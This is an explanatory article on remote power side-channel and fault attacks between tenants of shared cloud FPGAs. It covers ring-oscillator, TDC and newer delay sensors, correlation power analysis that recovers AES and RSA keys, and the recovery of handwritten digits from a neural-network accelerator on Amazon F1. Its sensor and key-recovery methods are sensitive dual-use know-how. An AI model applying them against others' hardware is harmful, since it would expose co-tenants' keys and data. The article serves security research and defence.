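# Power side channels and remote fault attacks on shared cloud FPGAs running neural networks

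## How circuits on one FPGA share a power supply

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic and wiring the user configures after manufacture. A processor runs instructions on fixed circuits, whereas an FPGA user designs the circuit itself, loads it onto the chip and can later replace it. Xilinx created the first commercially successful FPGA in 1985. *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture* (Boutros and Betz, 2023) lists mobile-phone base stations, network equipment and the testing of new chip designs among the main uses of FPGAs since then.

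Amazon and other cloud companies rent out FPGAs, and some customers run neural networks on them. To use the hardware more fully, researchers have proposed putting the circuits of several customers, or tenants, on one chip at the same time. These tenants would share a power supply, and *Practical Implementations of Remote Power Side-Channel and Fault-Injection Attacks on Multitenant FPGAs* (2023) describes two threats this creates. In a power side-channel attack, a tenant measures the supply to learn what a neighbour is computing. In a fault attack, it disturbs the supply until the neighbour's circuit gives wrong results. The attacker uses its own circuit on the FPGA for both, so neither attack requires a probe or a visit to the data centre.

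### The parts of an FPGA

The basic element is the look-up table, a very small memory that does the job of a logic gate. A table with K inputs stores 2^K bits, one for each combination of inputs, and the inputs select which bit comes out. In the two-input example in the textbook *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018), storing the bits 0, 0, 0, 1 makes an AND gate, and changing them to 0, 1, 1, 1 would make an OR gate. Flip-flops sit beside the tables, and each stores one bit and takes in a new value when the clock ticks. In FPGAs from AMD, which now owns Xilinx, one logic block has two slices, each with four six-input tables and eight flip-flops, according to the survey *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026).

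Any digital circuit can in principle be built from lookup tables and flip-flops alone, but arithmetic would then be slow and bulky. When two numbers are added, a carry may have to pass from the lowest bit all the way to the highest. Manufacturers therefore build in carry chains, which are fixed, fast connections from one bit position to the next. In a study that Boutros and Betz cite, a 32-bit adder runs 3.4 times as fast with a carry chain. Attackers also use carry chains to measure very short times, because a signal moves along them in small, regular steps. FPGAs also have ready-made arithmetic blocks for multiplication, usually called DSP blocks, and blocks of on-chip memory for data. Programmable wiring connects all these parts and commonly takes up half or more of the area.

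Millions of configuration bits, held in a file called the bitstream, determine what each table stores and which wires connect. A designer describes the circuit in a hardware language, and software translates it into tables and flip-flops, places them on the chip, routes the wires and writes out the bitstream. When the FPGA starts up, a controller on the chip loads this file into the configuration cells. The controller can also rewrite one part of the chip while the rest keeps working, which is called partial reconfiguration. Sharing between tenants depends on it.

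On average, a circuit built only from an FPGA's programmable logic takes up 35 times the area of the same circuit on a custom chip and runs at a quarter of the speed. For some neural networks, the FPGA's flexibility still justifies the extra area and lower speed. Boutros, Arora and Betz (2024), in *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture for Deep Learning*, point out that the dominant operation in these networks is multiply-accumulate, in which a circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. An FPGA can do this at whatever precision the network tolerates, down to single bits, and can pass results directly from one arithmetic unit to the next without going through memory. When the network changes, a new bitstream can be in service within weeks, whereas a new chip can take years. A circuit that performs a network's arithmetic in this way is called an accelerator.

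### Several tenants on one chip

The provider of a cloud FPGA reserves part of the chip for the shell, which connects the customer's logic to the server. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (Ahmed, Mandebi and colleagues, 2022) lists the shell's usual contents as control logic, a memory controller and the interface to the server's PCIe bus. On Amazon's F1 instances, the shell contains one of the four controllers for external memory. In the first generation of Microsoft's Catapult, which put FPGAs into the servers behind Bing, the shell took up 23% of the device.

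Customers can share the remaining area by taking turns or by occupying different parts of it at once. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (Zeitouni, Dessouky and Sadeghi, 2020) calls these temporal and spatial sharing. Under spatial sharing, the provider would divide the fabric into regions and load each tenant's bitstream into its own region by partial reconfiguration. No wires would directly connect the tenants' regions, and all traffic to memory or the server would go through the shell. The large cloud providers do not offer spatial sharing and rent each FPGA to one customer at a time.

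Such a division isolates the tenants logically, so neither can address the other's memory or connect to its signals. They remain electrically connected, however, because commercial FPGAs have a single power distribution network (PDN) for each supply voltage, and every region that runs at that voltage draws from it. Zeitouni and colleagues add that moving tenants apart on the chip would prevent crosstalk between neighbouring long wires but would not stop leakage through the supply.

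### From switching to slower logic

The PDN consists of a voltage regulator, capacitors that hold a small reserve of charge close to the chip, and a grid of metal wires that carries current to the logic. The wires have resistance R and inductance L. When the logic draws a current I, the voltage that reaches it falls short of the nominal value by approximately

V_drop = I·R + L·dI/dt

The term I·R depends on how much current flows, and L·dI/dt on how fast the current changes. In an illustrative circuit with a resistance of 1 milliohm and an inductance of 10 picohenries, a steady 10 amperes lowers the voltage by 10 millivolts through resistance. A rise from 0 to 10 amperes over a microsecond adds an inductive drop of 0.1 millivolts, while the same rise over a nanosecond adds 100 millivolts, a tenth of a 1-volt supply. The regulator corrects slow changes and the capacitors cover faster ones,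 but Zeitouni and colleagues note that neither can respond in time to the sharpest changes in demand, and the voltage then fluctuates from place to place and over time.

The current comes mostly from switching. Each time a wire inside the chip goes from 0 to 1 or back, a small capacitance charges or discharges. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the standard formula for the power this consumes:

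P = α·C·V²·f

Here C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and α the activity factor, meaning the share of the circuit that switches. A leakage current also flows even when nothing switches, but it is nearly constant over a short computation. For a given circuit at a given clock speed, C, V and f are also nearly constant. The activity factor varies from one clock cycle to the next, depending on the data.

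Lower voltage makes logic slower. A gate changes its output by charging or discharging the wire after it, and at a lower voltage its transistors pass less current, so the change takes longer. When one tenant's logic switches and the shared supply voltage dips, the other tenant's logic therefore slows down for a moment, even though the two tenants share no signal.

The effect of a slowdown depends on the clock period. Between two clock edges, a signal has to leave one flip-flop, pass through the logic and reach the next flip-flop. Suppose the clock period is 10 nanoseconds and the slowest path in a circuit takes 9. If a small voltage dip slows the logic by 2%, the path takes 9.18 nanoseconds. Every stored value is still correct, and only a circuit that times its own signals, such as a power side-channel sensor, could detect the dip. If a deep dip slows the logic by 15%, the path takes 10.35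 nanoseconds. The signal then arrives after the clock edge, and the flip-flop may store a wrong value, which is called a timing fault.

Causing faults therefore takes much more effort than eavesdropping. An eavesdropper can measure the voltage dips that the victim's workload already causes, and can average many repetitions to reduce noise. An attacker who wants to cause faults has to use up the victim's whole timing margin, which is large in some designs. *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (Moini, Tian and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment on an Intel Stratix 10 in which deliberately heavy power consumption caused no misclassifications by a neural network, because the circuit had large timing margins and the network was redundant. The threshold is lower on other devices. *Hacking the Fabric* (2024) cites work in which oscillating circuits on less than 12%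 of an FPGA's look-up tables caused excessive voltage fluctuations.

### What a convolution does to the supply

Most of the networks in these experiments classify images, and their main operation is convolution. The accelerator takes a small window of the image, often 3×3 pixels, and a kernel, a grid of the same size whose numbers the network learned in training. It multiplies each pixel by the kernel value in the same position and adds up the nine products. The sum is one number of the output. Then the window moves on by one pixel. With p for pixels and w for kernel values, the output at position (x, y) is

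O(x, y) = Σ w(a, b) · p(x+a, y+b), with a and b each running from 0 to 2

A layer applies many kernels to the same image, and each kernel produces its own output map. Further steps typically shrink these maps and apply a simple non-linear function before the next layer takes them as input. Moini and colleagues attacked a network that recognizes handwritten digits in 28×28-pixel images. Its first layer applies 64 kernels at 784 window positions each, which requires about 450,000 multiplications. The network is a binarized neural network (BNN), in which all weights are −1 or +1, so the hardware only adds or subtracts each pixel. In each clock cycle, their circuit takes in one new pixel, shifts the older ones along, and uses a tree of adders to combine the nine values in the window into one output. An attacker who knows when the layer starts can therefore match each moment of a power measurement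 to a place in the image.

Take a kernel with the rows (+1, −1, +1), (−1, +1, +1) and (+1, +1, −1), and let it slide across the left edge of a bright pen stroke. Each of the three image rows reads 0, 0, 0, 250, 250, 250. When the window covers columns 2 to 4, only its right-hand column is bright, and the sum is 250 + 250 − 250 = 250. The four positions give:

| Columns in the window | Output | Output in binary | Bits changed from previous output |
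|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0 | 0000000000 | (start) |
| 2–4 | 250 | 0011111010 | 6 |
| 3–5 | 500 | 0111110100 | 4 |
| 4–6 | 750 | 1011101110 | 5 |

Over plain background the output goes from 0 to 0 and no bit changes. At the stroke, four to six output bits flip per cycle, and many more flip inside the adder tree. More flips mean a larger α, more current and a deeper dip. (In this simplified picture, a perfectly uniform bright area would also go quiet once the window was wholly inside it. Pen strokes are only a few pixels wide, so that rarely happens with digits.)

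Moini and colleagues measured the effect directly on a laboratory board with a 1-volt supply, averaging ten runs of the same image. The voltage dips ranged from 0 to about 6 millivolts. They were mostly below a boundary just under 2 millivolts in cycles that processed background, and mostly above it in cycles that processed the digit. The board makes the attack somewhat easier because it is a research model without the capacitors that would normally smooth the supply. Even so, the largest dips were less than 1% of the supply voltage.

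Brightness is only a rough guide to switching. Sanjaya and colleagues define two measures that come closer. The Hamming weight of a binary word is the number of ones in it, so 10110010 has weight 4. The Hamming distance between two words is the number of positions in which they differ, which the last column of the table shows. The difference between brightness and these measures hardly matters for digits, since most pixels are close to 0 or 255, which have weights of 0 and 8. It matters a great deal in a photograph, where the grey levels 127 and 128 look the same but 127 is 01111111, with a weight of 7, and 128 is 10000000, with a weight of 1. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) therefore treats Hamming weight as the physically sound account of what leaks, and the idea that power measurements follow brightness as an optimistic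 idealisation.

### The usual threat model

Most of the experiments assume that the attacker and victim each have a circuit on the same FPGA at the same time. They also assume that the attacker is an ordinary remote customer who can load any design the provider accepts, but has no physical access to the chip and cannot bypass the logical isolation. The victim may encrypt images sent to the FPGA and results sent back, but this does not help during the computation, because the accelerator has to decrypt an image before it can convolve it.

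The attacks differ in their other assumptions, which affect how significant each result is. Moini and colleagues' attack does not require knowledge of the network's weights, but the victim must process the same image many times, which they consider common in video surveillance. Etim and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and can tell when the first layer begins. Knowing how the hardware schedules the work also helps. They argue that many accelerators come from public tools and that a burst of traffic on the PCIe bus could reveal when the first layer starts. They ran their tests with only the attacker and victim on the chip, a much quieter setting than a busy cloud server.

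The same attack could also work on an FPGA with a single customer. Designers often buy parts of their circuits from other companies, and Moini and colleagues observe that such a part could contain a hidden sensor.

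## The 2018 experiments that measured power with FPGA logic

Kocher, Jaffe and Jun introduced power analysis in 1999 as an attack on encryption hardware. The attacker connects an oscilloscope to the power supply, records many encryptions and works out the secret key from small differences in the current. For almost twenty years this seemed to require physical access to the device. In 2018 two groups replaced the oscilloscope with logic on the FPGA itself. Zhao and Suh, in *FPGA-Based Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks*, measured power with ring oscillators and extracted a key for the RSA cipher. Schellenberg, Gnad and colleagues, in *An Inside Job*, used a time-to-digital converter and extracted a key for AES, the most common cipher for bulk encryption. The later attacks on neural networks use the same kinds of sensors.

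Many FPGAs have built-in power sensors, but these take too few readings per second to catch a dip that lasts nanoseconds. In the dissertation *Remote Attacks on FPGA Hardware*, which gives a full account of the AES experiment, Gnad (2020) calls these sensors inappropriate for side-channel analysis. Both groups therefore measured signal delay, which grows when the supply voltage falls.

### Ring oscillators and the RSA key

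A ring oscillator (RO) is a loop with an odd number of inverters. An inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so a signal that has gone once round the loop comes back reversed, and the loop never settles. The speed at which it oscillates depends on the delay of its gates and wires, and so on the voltage. A counter next to the loop counts the oscillations during a fixed window W. At frequency f the count is f·W, and if a dip slows the loop by a fraction Δf/f, the count falls by

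ΔN = f·W·(Δf/f)

If a loop oscillates at 500 MHz and a dip slows it by 0.1%, the count changes by one only after 1,000 oscillations, which take 2 microseconds. A victim with a 125 MHz clock completes 250 cycles in that time, and the dip would have to last for all of them. A dip lasting a single cycle would change the count by 0.004.

An attacker can partly overcome this limit by running several loops side by side to get a larger total count, and by averaging over many repetitions, but neither method shortens the window. Averaging reveals fractions of a count because the loops are at a different point in their oscillation each time the window opens.

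A slow sensor is good enough to attack RSA. RSA decrypts a message by raising it to a secret power, usually working through the bits of that power one at a time. The circuit squares an intermediate result for every bit, and also performs a multiplication if the bit is 1. The numbers have a thousand or more bits, so a single multiplication typically takes a compact circuit hundreds or thousands of cycles. At 125 MHz, a multiplication of 1,000 cycles lasts 8 microseconds, or four of the windows in the example. The extra multiplication for a 1 draws more current, which lowers the sensor's count, so the attacker can read the key from the power trace more or less directly.

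Zhao and Suh did this to an RSA circuit on the same FPGA as their sensor. They then used the sensor against a conventional processor, which some chips combine with an FPGA. The processor ran an RSA program protected against timing attacks, which infer the key from how long the program takes, but the power readings defeated that protection. This result widens the threat considerably because the victim's secret was never on the FPGA.

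AES is much harder to follow with an oscillator. The AES circuit in *An Inside Job* finishes an encryption in 50 cycles at 24 MHz, about 2.1 microseconds. The oscillator in the example would produce roughly one reading in that time.

### How a time-to-digital converter works

A time-to-digital converter (TDC) can take a reading in every clock cycle. Zick and colleagues built a voltage sensor of this type on an FPGA in 2013 to detect attackers who tamper with the power supply. The sensor sends a signal edge, a change from 0 to 1, into a line of delay elements and records how far the edge has travelled after a fixed time T.

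The edge first passes through an adjustable delay, which takes up most of T. It then enters a carry chain, the fast wiring that an FPGA provides for addition. Each step of the chain has a tap, a connection to a flip-flop. Schellenberg and colleagues used latches, a related kind of storage element. At the end of T, every flip-flop stores its input. The ones that the edge has passed store a 1 and the others a 0, so a chain with ten taps might hold 1111111000. The reading is the Hamming weight of this word, here 7. If the victim draws more current, the voltage dips, the edge travels more slowly, and the next word might be 1111100000, a reading of 5.

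In real chains, some taps switch earlier than taps that precede them in the chain, so a stray 0 can appear among the ones. Counting the ones gives the same answer whatever their order. Schellenberg and colleagues instead looked for the last 1 in the chain and corrected for stray bits.

The adjustable delay lets the chain be much shorter than one that covers all of T. If T is 8 nanoseconds, one cycle of a 125 MHz clock, and each tap adds 5 picoseconds, covering all of T would take 1,600 taps. A chain of 64 taps covers only 320 picoseconds, so the attacker sets the initial delay to about 7.84 nanoseconds, which makes the edge stop near the middle of the chain when the FPGA is idle. Every reading is all ones if the delay is so short that the edge runs off the end of the chain, and all zeros if it is so long that the edge doesn't reach the chain in time. Delays vary with temperature, between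 chips and even between parts of one chip, so the attacker has to calibrate the sensor where it will run.

The sensitivity follows from the same quantities. Let τ be the delay of one tap, and suppose that a dip slows every element by a fraction Δd/d. By the time T is up, the edge has fallen behind by about T·(Δd/d). Dividing by the delay of a tap gives the change in the reading:

ΔH ≈ T·(Δd/d)/τ

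If T is 8 nanoseconds and each tap takes 5 picoseconds, a 0.1% slowdown delays the edge by 8 picoseconds, or 1.6 taps. The TDC therefore detects in one cycle a slowdown that the oscillator would need 250 cycles to detect. The formula uses all of T, not just the time spent in the carry chain, because the initial delay also slows down.

The 5-picosecond tap is an illustrative value. Gnad measured an average of 11.7 picoseconds per tap on a Xilinx Virtex-6, with a travel time of 5 nanoseconds. At those values, a 0.1% slowdown moves the edge by only 0.4 of a tap, so many single readings would not change and the attacker would have to average repeated readings. Large disturbances are easy to see on the same sensor. When 8% of the chip's flip-flops started switching together after several seconds of rest, the delay rose by up to 225 picoseconds, or about 19 taps.

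The formula also implies that a slower sensor clock, with a longer T, gives larger swings. In the AES experiment, the readings varied over a range of 6 when the sensor ran at 96 MHz and 15 at 24 MHz. The range increased by a factor of 2.5 rather than the predicted 4, likely because the dips are short and part of a longer measurement falls outside them.

### Correlation power analysis on AES

Even with a reading in every cycle, an attacker cannot read an AES key directly off a trace the way Zhao and Suh could with RSA, because AES performs the same steps whatever the key, and only the data differ. Attackers instead find the key with a statistical method called correlation power analysis.

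AES with a 128-bit key processes 16 bytes at a time in ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte with another from a fixed table and combines the result with a round key, which the circuit derives from the secret key. The attacker sees the encrypted output and guesses one byte of the last round key. There are only 256 possibilities. For each guess, the attacker undoes the last step of the encryption and obtains the value that the circuit would have held just before it. The Hamming weight of that value, or its Hamming distance from the value it replaced, serves as a prediction of the power. After doing this for many encryptions, the attacker compares the predictions p with the sensor readings m at one moment of the trace:

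ρ = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √( Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² )

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which lies between −1 and 1, and p̄ and m̄ are the averages. Predictions based on the right guess follow the readings because they use values that occurred in the circuit. The correlation for a wrong guess, whose values did not occur, tends to zero as the traces accumulate.

Suppose that three encryptions give sensor readings of 117, 116 and 115. If the weights predicted under the right guess are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is −1 (negative because more power means a lower reading). The weights predicted under a wrong guess might be 6, 2 and 4, which have a correlation of 0.5 by chance. With n traces, chance correlations are typically around 1/√n, so the attacker needs more traces when the true correlation is weaker, and four times as many when it is half as strong.

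The attacker repeats the procedure for each of the 16 bytes, which takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trying every key. The steps that derive the round keys can be reversed, so the attacker can compute the original key from the last round key.

Schellenberg and colleagues tested this on a Sakura-G, a board designed for side-channel research, with a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA. The AES circuit was small, with 862 look-up tables and 265 flip-flops, and the clock was the only signal it shared with the sensor. For comparison, they measured the same encryptions with an oscilloscope, whose traces had about 120 distinct levels. Only some bits of each byte leaked strongly on this circuit, so they predicted a single bit and reported the results for the bit that leaked most.

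With 5,000 traces, the right guess reached a correlation of about −0.3 on the oscilloscope and −0.2 on the sensor. Both stand out clearly from the value of around 0.014 that chance alone would give. The sensor did well with so few levels mainly because it shared a clock with the AES circuit and always sampled at the same points in the clock cycle. The oscilloscope had its own time base and needed a far higher sampling rate. *Evaluating, Exploiting, and Hiding Power Side-Channel Leakage of Remote FPGAs*, a later thesis, also reports that FPGA sensors gave results comparable to those from state-of-the-art measuring equipment.

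In a second test, the group moved the sensor as far from the AES circuit as the chip allowed. The correlation fell only slightly, which supports Zeitouni and colleagues' point that distance between tenants does not stop leakage through the power supply.

The set-up favoured the attacker. The board makes power measurements easy, nothing else of any size was running, and a debugging cable carried the readings out. The cable matters least, since a real tenant could send the data over its own connection. An attacker also has to know when an encryption starts, and Gnad points out that the first round causes a dip large enough to mark it. The group collected similar traces on ordinary Artix-7 and Zynq-7000 boards, and a later experiment recovered key bytes on an FPGA from another manufacturer, Lattice, with 10,000 encryptions.

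### The same attack on Amazon's FPGAs

A data-centre FPGA is much larger than a Spartan-6, and its board is not designed for measuring power. In 2020, Glamočanin, Coulon and colleagues tried the attack on an F1 instance, an Amazon cloud server with a Xilinx Virtex UltraScale+ FPGA, and reported the results in *Are Cloud FPGAs Really Vulnerable to Power Analysis Attacks?* They used a time-to-digital converter (TDC) as the sensor because Amazon did not accept ordinary ring oscillators, which are also too slow for AES. F1 customers did not share chips, so the researchers rented a whole FPGA and put both the victim and the sensor on it, with a column of unused arithmetic blocks between them.

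The signal was very weak. The sensor had 160 taps but produced only five different readings across all the traces: 113, 115, 116, 117 and 121. Averaging a hundred traces still made the loading of the data and all ten rounds clearly visible. The group recovered all 16 bytes of the key with 500,000 traces. For the byte whose results they plot, the correlation stayed below 0.01. Chance correlations with that many traces are around 0.0014, so the correct guess exceeded them by only a small multiple. The Spartan-6 experiment had a wide margin with a hundredth of the traces.

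On this generation of chips, the carry chain's taps do not switch in numerical order, so looking for the last 1 gives misleading readings. The group worked out the true order from the design software's timing data and rearranged the taps. Without the rearrangement, they needed a million traces to recover the full key.

They then repeated both versions 30 times, restarting the instance each time so that Amazon might assign a different chip. They recovered the entire key in 42% of the attempts. The success rate for single bytes was only a little higher, at 48%. If each byte had succeeded independently, all 16 would almost never have succeeded together, so a run must usually have recovered either nearly the whole key or very little of it. This suggests that success depended on the particular chip or its condition at the time. Glamočanin and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in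 manufacturing and temperature.

They did not measure the chip's noise separately, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from noise and how much from a smaller signal. A small AES circuit is a tiny part of the load on such a large chip, so its dips are probably smaller. Some of the conditions also helped the attack. The AES circuit ran at only 8 MHz, which gave the sensor twelve readings per cycle, and it sent the sensor a signal at the start of each encryption. An attacker on a busy, shared chip would have neither advantage. However, half a million encryptions under one key is not unusual for a server. The experiment also removed the main doubt about the 2018 results, which was whether they depended on laboratory boards.

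### Later sensors

Sensor designers have since tried to make the circuits smaller, easier to place and harder to detect with the automatic checks a provider might run. All the newer sensors still measure delay, but in different parts of the FPGA.

| Sensor | What slows down | Resolution | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring oscillators | A loop of inverters | Whole oscillations per window | 128 slices for a set of 64 |
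| TDC | A carry chain | About 12 picoseconds per tap on a Virtex-6 | 34 slices |
| VITI | A short row of gates in look-up tables | Four taps, so five possible readings | 8 slices and two delay elements |
| Routing-delay sensor | The wires between logic blocks | Small differences in wire delay | About 40 slices |
| MUXLeak | Multiplexers and the wires between them | 128 taps, about 0.9 nanoseconds apart in a column, with finer steps between columns | 160 multiplexers and 128 flip-flops |

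Udugama, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2022), in *VITI*, reduced the sensor's size the most. Gates in look-up tables are slower than a carry chain, so each tap is coarse, but a row of four is enough to catch an edge at the boundary between two readings. A small control circuit adjusts the delay until the edge sits there. On a Sakura-G board, about 13,000 traces from this sensor cut the number of possible AES keys to 2⁷⁵. A TDC needed about 29,000 traces to reach the same number, and 64 ring oscillators needed almost 100,000. Around 20,000 traces from VITI were enough to recover the complete key.

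The comparison probably favors VITI too much, because Udugama and colleagues rebuilt the two older sensors from published descriptions and tuned only the TDC's initial delay. In *MUXLeak*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues raise the more serious objection that VITI's calibration requires the victim's cooperation. The control circuit waits for a signal that the victim has started working, which an isolated tenant would not receive. An attacker could perhaps use the first large dip instead, as Gnad suggests for lining up traces, but would have to detect it before the sensor is properly calibrated.

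Udugama and colleagues also tested the effects of noise from other circuits and of sensor position, which matter for any sensor on a shared chip. When they added four AES circuits that encrypted random data with random keys, the number of traces needed to recover a nearly complete key rose from 13,000 to 91,000. They also tried the sensor in 17 places on the chip and found that results depended heavily on position, but not simply on distance to the victim. Because the supply network is uneven, a distant sensor in a sensitive spot could do better than a near one.

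Spielmann and colleagues replaced the carry chain with ordinary wires. Their routing-delay sensor sends one signal to many flip-flops over wires of different lengths, so it reaches them at slightly different times. In tests on a laboratory board and a data-centre card, recovering a full AES key took on average 35% fewer traces than with a TDC. The sensor can also be placed almost anywhere, whereas a carry chain has to run in a vertical column. Calibration is again the weak point, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as extremely complex because wire delays are so small.

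MUXLeak consists of multiplexers, small switches that pass on one of two inputs. The attacker calibrates it while the victim is idle, by choosing the setting at which about half the taps read 1, so the victim does not have to cooperate. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a TDC at eight positions on a Basys 3, a small teaching board. With MUXLeak, they recovered full AES keys from 20,000 to 45,000 traces, or 33,900 on average, compared with 48,200 for the TDC. The TDC did better at one position. When they varied the victim's load, both sensors' readings changed almost linearly with it, with correlations of −0.98 for MUXLeak and −0.99 for the TDC. MUXLeak's advantage over the TDC is therefore modest. Its main attraction is that it avoids both loops and carry chains.

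In *Stealthy Logic Misuse for Power Analysis Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, Gnad, Meyers and colleagues measure power without a purpose-built sensor, using logic that also has an innocent use. When an adder adds 1 to a number whose bits are all ones, a carry has to pass through every bit in turn. If the clock is too fast for the carry to reach the end, the upper bits of the stored result are wrong. The number of correct bits shows how far the carry got, so the adder works like a TDC. A multiplier can also work this way, but its internal paths differ in length less regularly, so the attacker first has to find out which output bits respond to the voltage.

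## Recovering handwritten digits on Amazon's FPGAs

Recovering an image can be simpler than recovering an AES key, which requires testing guesses about the key, because many convolution circuits process the image one pixel at a time and draw more current at the bright parts. In *I Know What You See*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) used this to recover handwritten digits from a neural network on an FPGA, but they needed physical access to the board to measure its power with an oscilloscope. Moini and colleagues then replaced the oscilloscope with a time-to-digital converter (TDC), the carry-chain sensor from the AES experiments, and tried the attack on three local boards and on Amazon's F1 servers.

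The victim is a binarized neural network (BNN) trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. It has two convolution layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. It classifies 98.24% of the test digits correctly. From the second convolution layer on, both inputs and weights are either −1 or +1. The first layer is the natural target because it processes the image itself, whose pixel values range from 0 to 255.

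The attacker's TDC has 256 taps and no wires to the victim. It takes one reading per clock cycle and stores it in on-chip memory, and the attacker collects the readings after the convolution. The victim ran at 50 MHz on the ChipWhisperer, the laboratory board without smoothing capacitors, and at 100 or 120 MHz on the other boards. Moini and colleagues list these speeds in both of their papers on the attack, although Etim and colleagues describe the experiments as using victim clocks of 1 to 5 MHz. Etim and colleagues give 100 to 300 MHz as the usual range for accelerators on cloud FPGAs, so on every board except the ChipWhisperer the victim ran at a realistic speed, near the low end of that range.

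### Why the first layer leaks

The convolution circuit takes in one pixel per clock cycle and keeps three rows of 28 pixels in a line buffer, a long shift register. The last pixel of each row passes into the next row, and the last three pixels of each row together form the 3×3 window.

The adder tree switches far more over a pen stroke than over black background, so the supply voltage dips further. Wei and colleagues estimated with a power simulator that the convolution unit uses more than 80% of the power in a line buffer design. The dips therefore come mostly from the arithmetic on the image rather than the surrounding memory.

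Each bright pixel stays in a 3×3 window for three cycles, then returns for three more on each of the next two rows. A cycle is quiet only if the whole window is clear of the stroke, so the recovered strokes are thicker than the real ones, and a 1 can look like an 8. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of window size by giving the recovered digits to a separate network that recognises 99.2% of the originals. It recognised 81.6% of the digits recovered from a circuit with a 3×3 window, but only 64.6% with a 5×5 window.

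### From sensor readings to a picture

The attacker starts by recording the first of the layer's 64 kernels while the victim processes the same image repeatedly. The attacker then averages the runs cycle by cycle, which leaves 784 numbers, one for each pixel. Averaging is essential because the signal is small. On the ChipWhisperer, where each tap of the sensor took about 25 picoseconds, the largest dips were little more than one tap after averaging and filtering. Each reading is a whole number of taps, but random noise varies the readings from run to run, so their average can show fractions of a tap. If the noise is independent from run to run, averaging 3,000 runs reduces it by a factor of about 55, the square root of 3,000.

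The averaged readings also drift slowly as the supply voltage settles. To remove the drift, Moini and colleagues subtract the average of the previous ten cycles from each reading and take the absolute value. If the last ten readings averaged 121.4 and the current one is 120.6, the result is 0.8. A bright area much wider than ten pixels lowers the running average, so the filter partly removes it too. Pen strokes are narrow enough to avoid most of this effect.

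Next, the attacker decides which cycles belong to the digit. A histogram of the 784 values has a tall peak near zero, from the background, and a long tail of larger values, from the strokes. The attacker sets a threshold where the counts fall off steeply, then marks every pixel above it white and the rest black. This rule, from Wei and colleagues, requires neither the network's weights nor example images, but it needs enough plain background to produce the peak.

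The last step applies the Rudin-Osher-Fatemi algorithm, a standard method for removing noise from images. It computes an image that stays close to the noisy one while keeping the total difference between neighbouring pixels small. This removes isolated specks and mostly preserves the edges of the strokes.

### How good the recovered images are

Moini and colleagues score each recovered image by its correlation with the original across all 784 pixels, using the same coefficient as the AES attacks. They report the scores as percentages, with a maximum of 79% on a local board, but these are not percentages of correct pixels. Their main test image, a 6, has 125 foreground pixels, so a completely black image would get 84% of its pixels right without showing any of the digit. As a rough guide to the scores, if the original were purely black and white, a recovered image that included all 125 foreground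 pixels and wrongly added 75 others would have a correlation of 0.74, or 74%.

They measured two positions of the sensor, next to the victim and on the far side of the chip:

| Board | Runs | Adjacent, raw | Adjacent, denoised | Across the chip, raw | Across the chip, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCU104 | 3,000 | 0.745 | 0.791 | 0.594 | 0.655 |
| VCU118 | 3,000 | 0.678 | 0.738 | 0.646 | 0.697 |
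| AWS F1 | 6,000 | 0.671 | 0.716 | 0.426 | 0.547 |

The VCU118 has the same model of FPGA as the F1 servers. With the sensor next to the victim, the two platforms gave almost the same result, although F1 needed twice as many runs. On F1, Amazon's shell was running throughout, and the researchers had no control over the server around the chip. This is good evidence that the leak can still be measured with the power supply of a real data-centre board.

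The effect of distance is harder to isolate. Placing the sensor farther from the victim lowered the score by only 0.04 on the VCU118, but by 0.17 on F1. The F1 chip consists of three separate dies, and in the distant test the researchers moved the victim to a die that also holds part of the shell, so the lower score reflects the shell's power use as well as the distance. Moini and colleagues think the shell had a modest influence, but they did not test its effect separately from that of distance. The recovered 6 remained recognisable on both local boards with the sensor on the far side.

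Averaging more runs helps a great deal at first and then hardly at all. In *Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in FPGAs*, a shorter conference paper on the same attack, Moini, Tian and colleagues report that the correlation on the ZCU104 before denoising was 0.19 after 100 runs, 0.61 after 500, 0.65 after 1,000 and 0.75 after 3,000. In the longer paper it is still 0.75 after 6,000. The remaining errors therefore probably come from the method, which thickens the strokes and turns every grey pixel black or white, rather than from random noise, which more averaging would reduce.

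Moini and colleagues judged by eye that the digit becomes recognisable after about 200 runs. The correlations in the table come from one image. They recovered recognisable pictures of all ten digits but, unlike Wei and colleagues, did not run a classifier on a large set of recovered images. The attack's success rate over many different images is therefore unknown.

Wei and colleagues recovered silhouettes from only one run per image, using an oscilloscope that took 2.5 billion samples a second and a board that was built for measuring power and could amplify the signal. An attacker on a shared FPGA gets one coarse reading per cycle and compensates by repeating the run.

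### Loading the supply to see better

A tenant can also try to make the victim's voltage dips easier to measure. Earlier work found that small voltage changes show up more clearly when the chip is under a heavy, steady load. Moini and colleagues tested this on the VCU118 with 50,000 ring oscillators, in 50 groups of 1,000, that served only to draw current. They placed the oscillators away from the sensor and the victim to limit the effect of heat.

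The recovered images looked better with the oscillators on. The group shows this in pairs of pictures but gives no correlations, so the size of the gain is unclear. One plausible reason is that the same further drop in voltage slows logic more when the voltage is already low. The method would be hard to use on F1 in this form because Amazon rejects ordinary ring oscillators.

### Would the attack work against a real customer?

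Because F1 customers do not share chips, Moini and colleagues put the victim and the attacker into a single design and loaded it themselves. They kept the two circuits physically apart with no direct connection, and they claim only that this approximates a shared chip. The approximation is electrically sound, because current flows through the same supply network whoever owns the circuits. But the setup also helped the attacker, because the sensor and the victim took their clock from the same source and the researchers knew when the first layer began.

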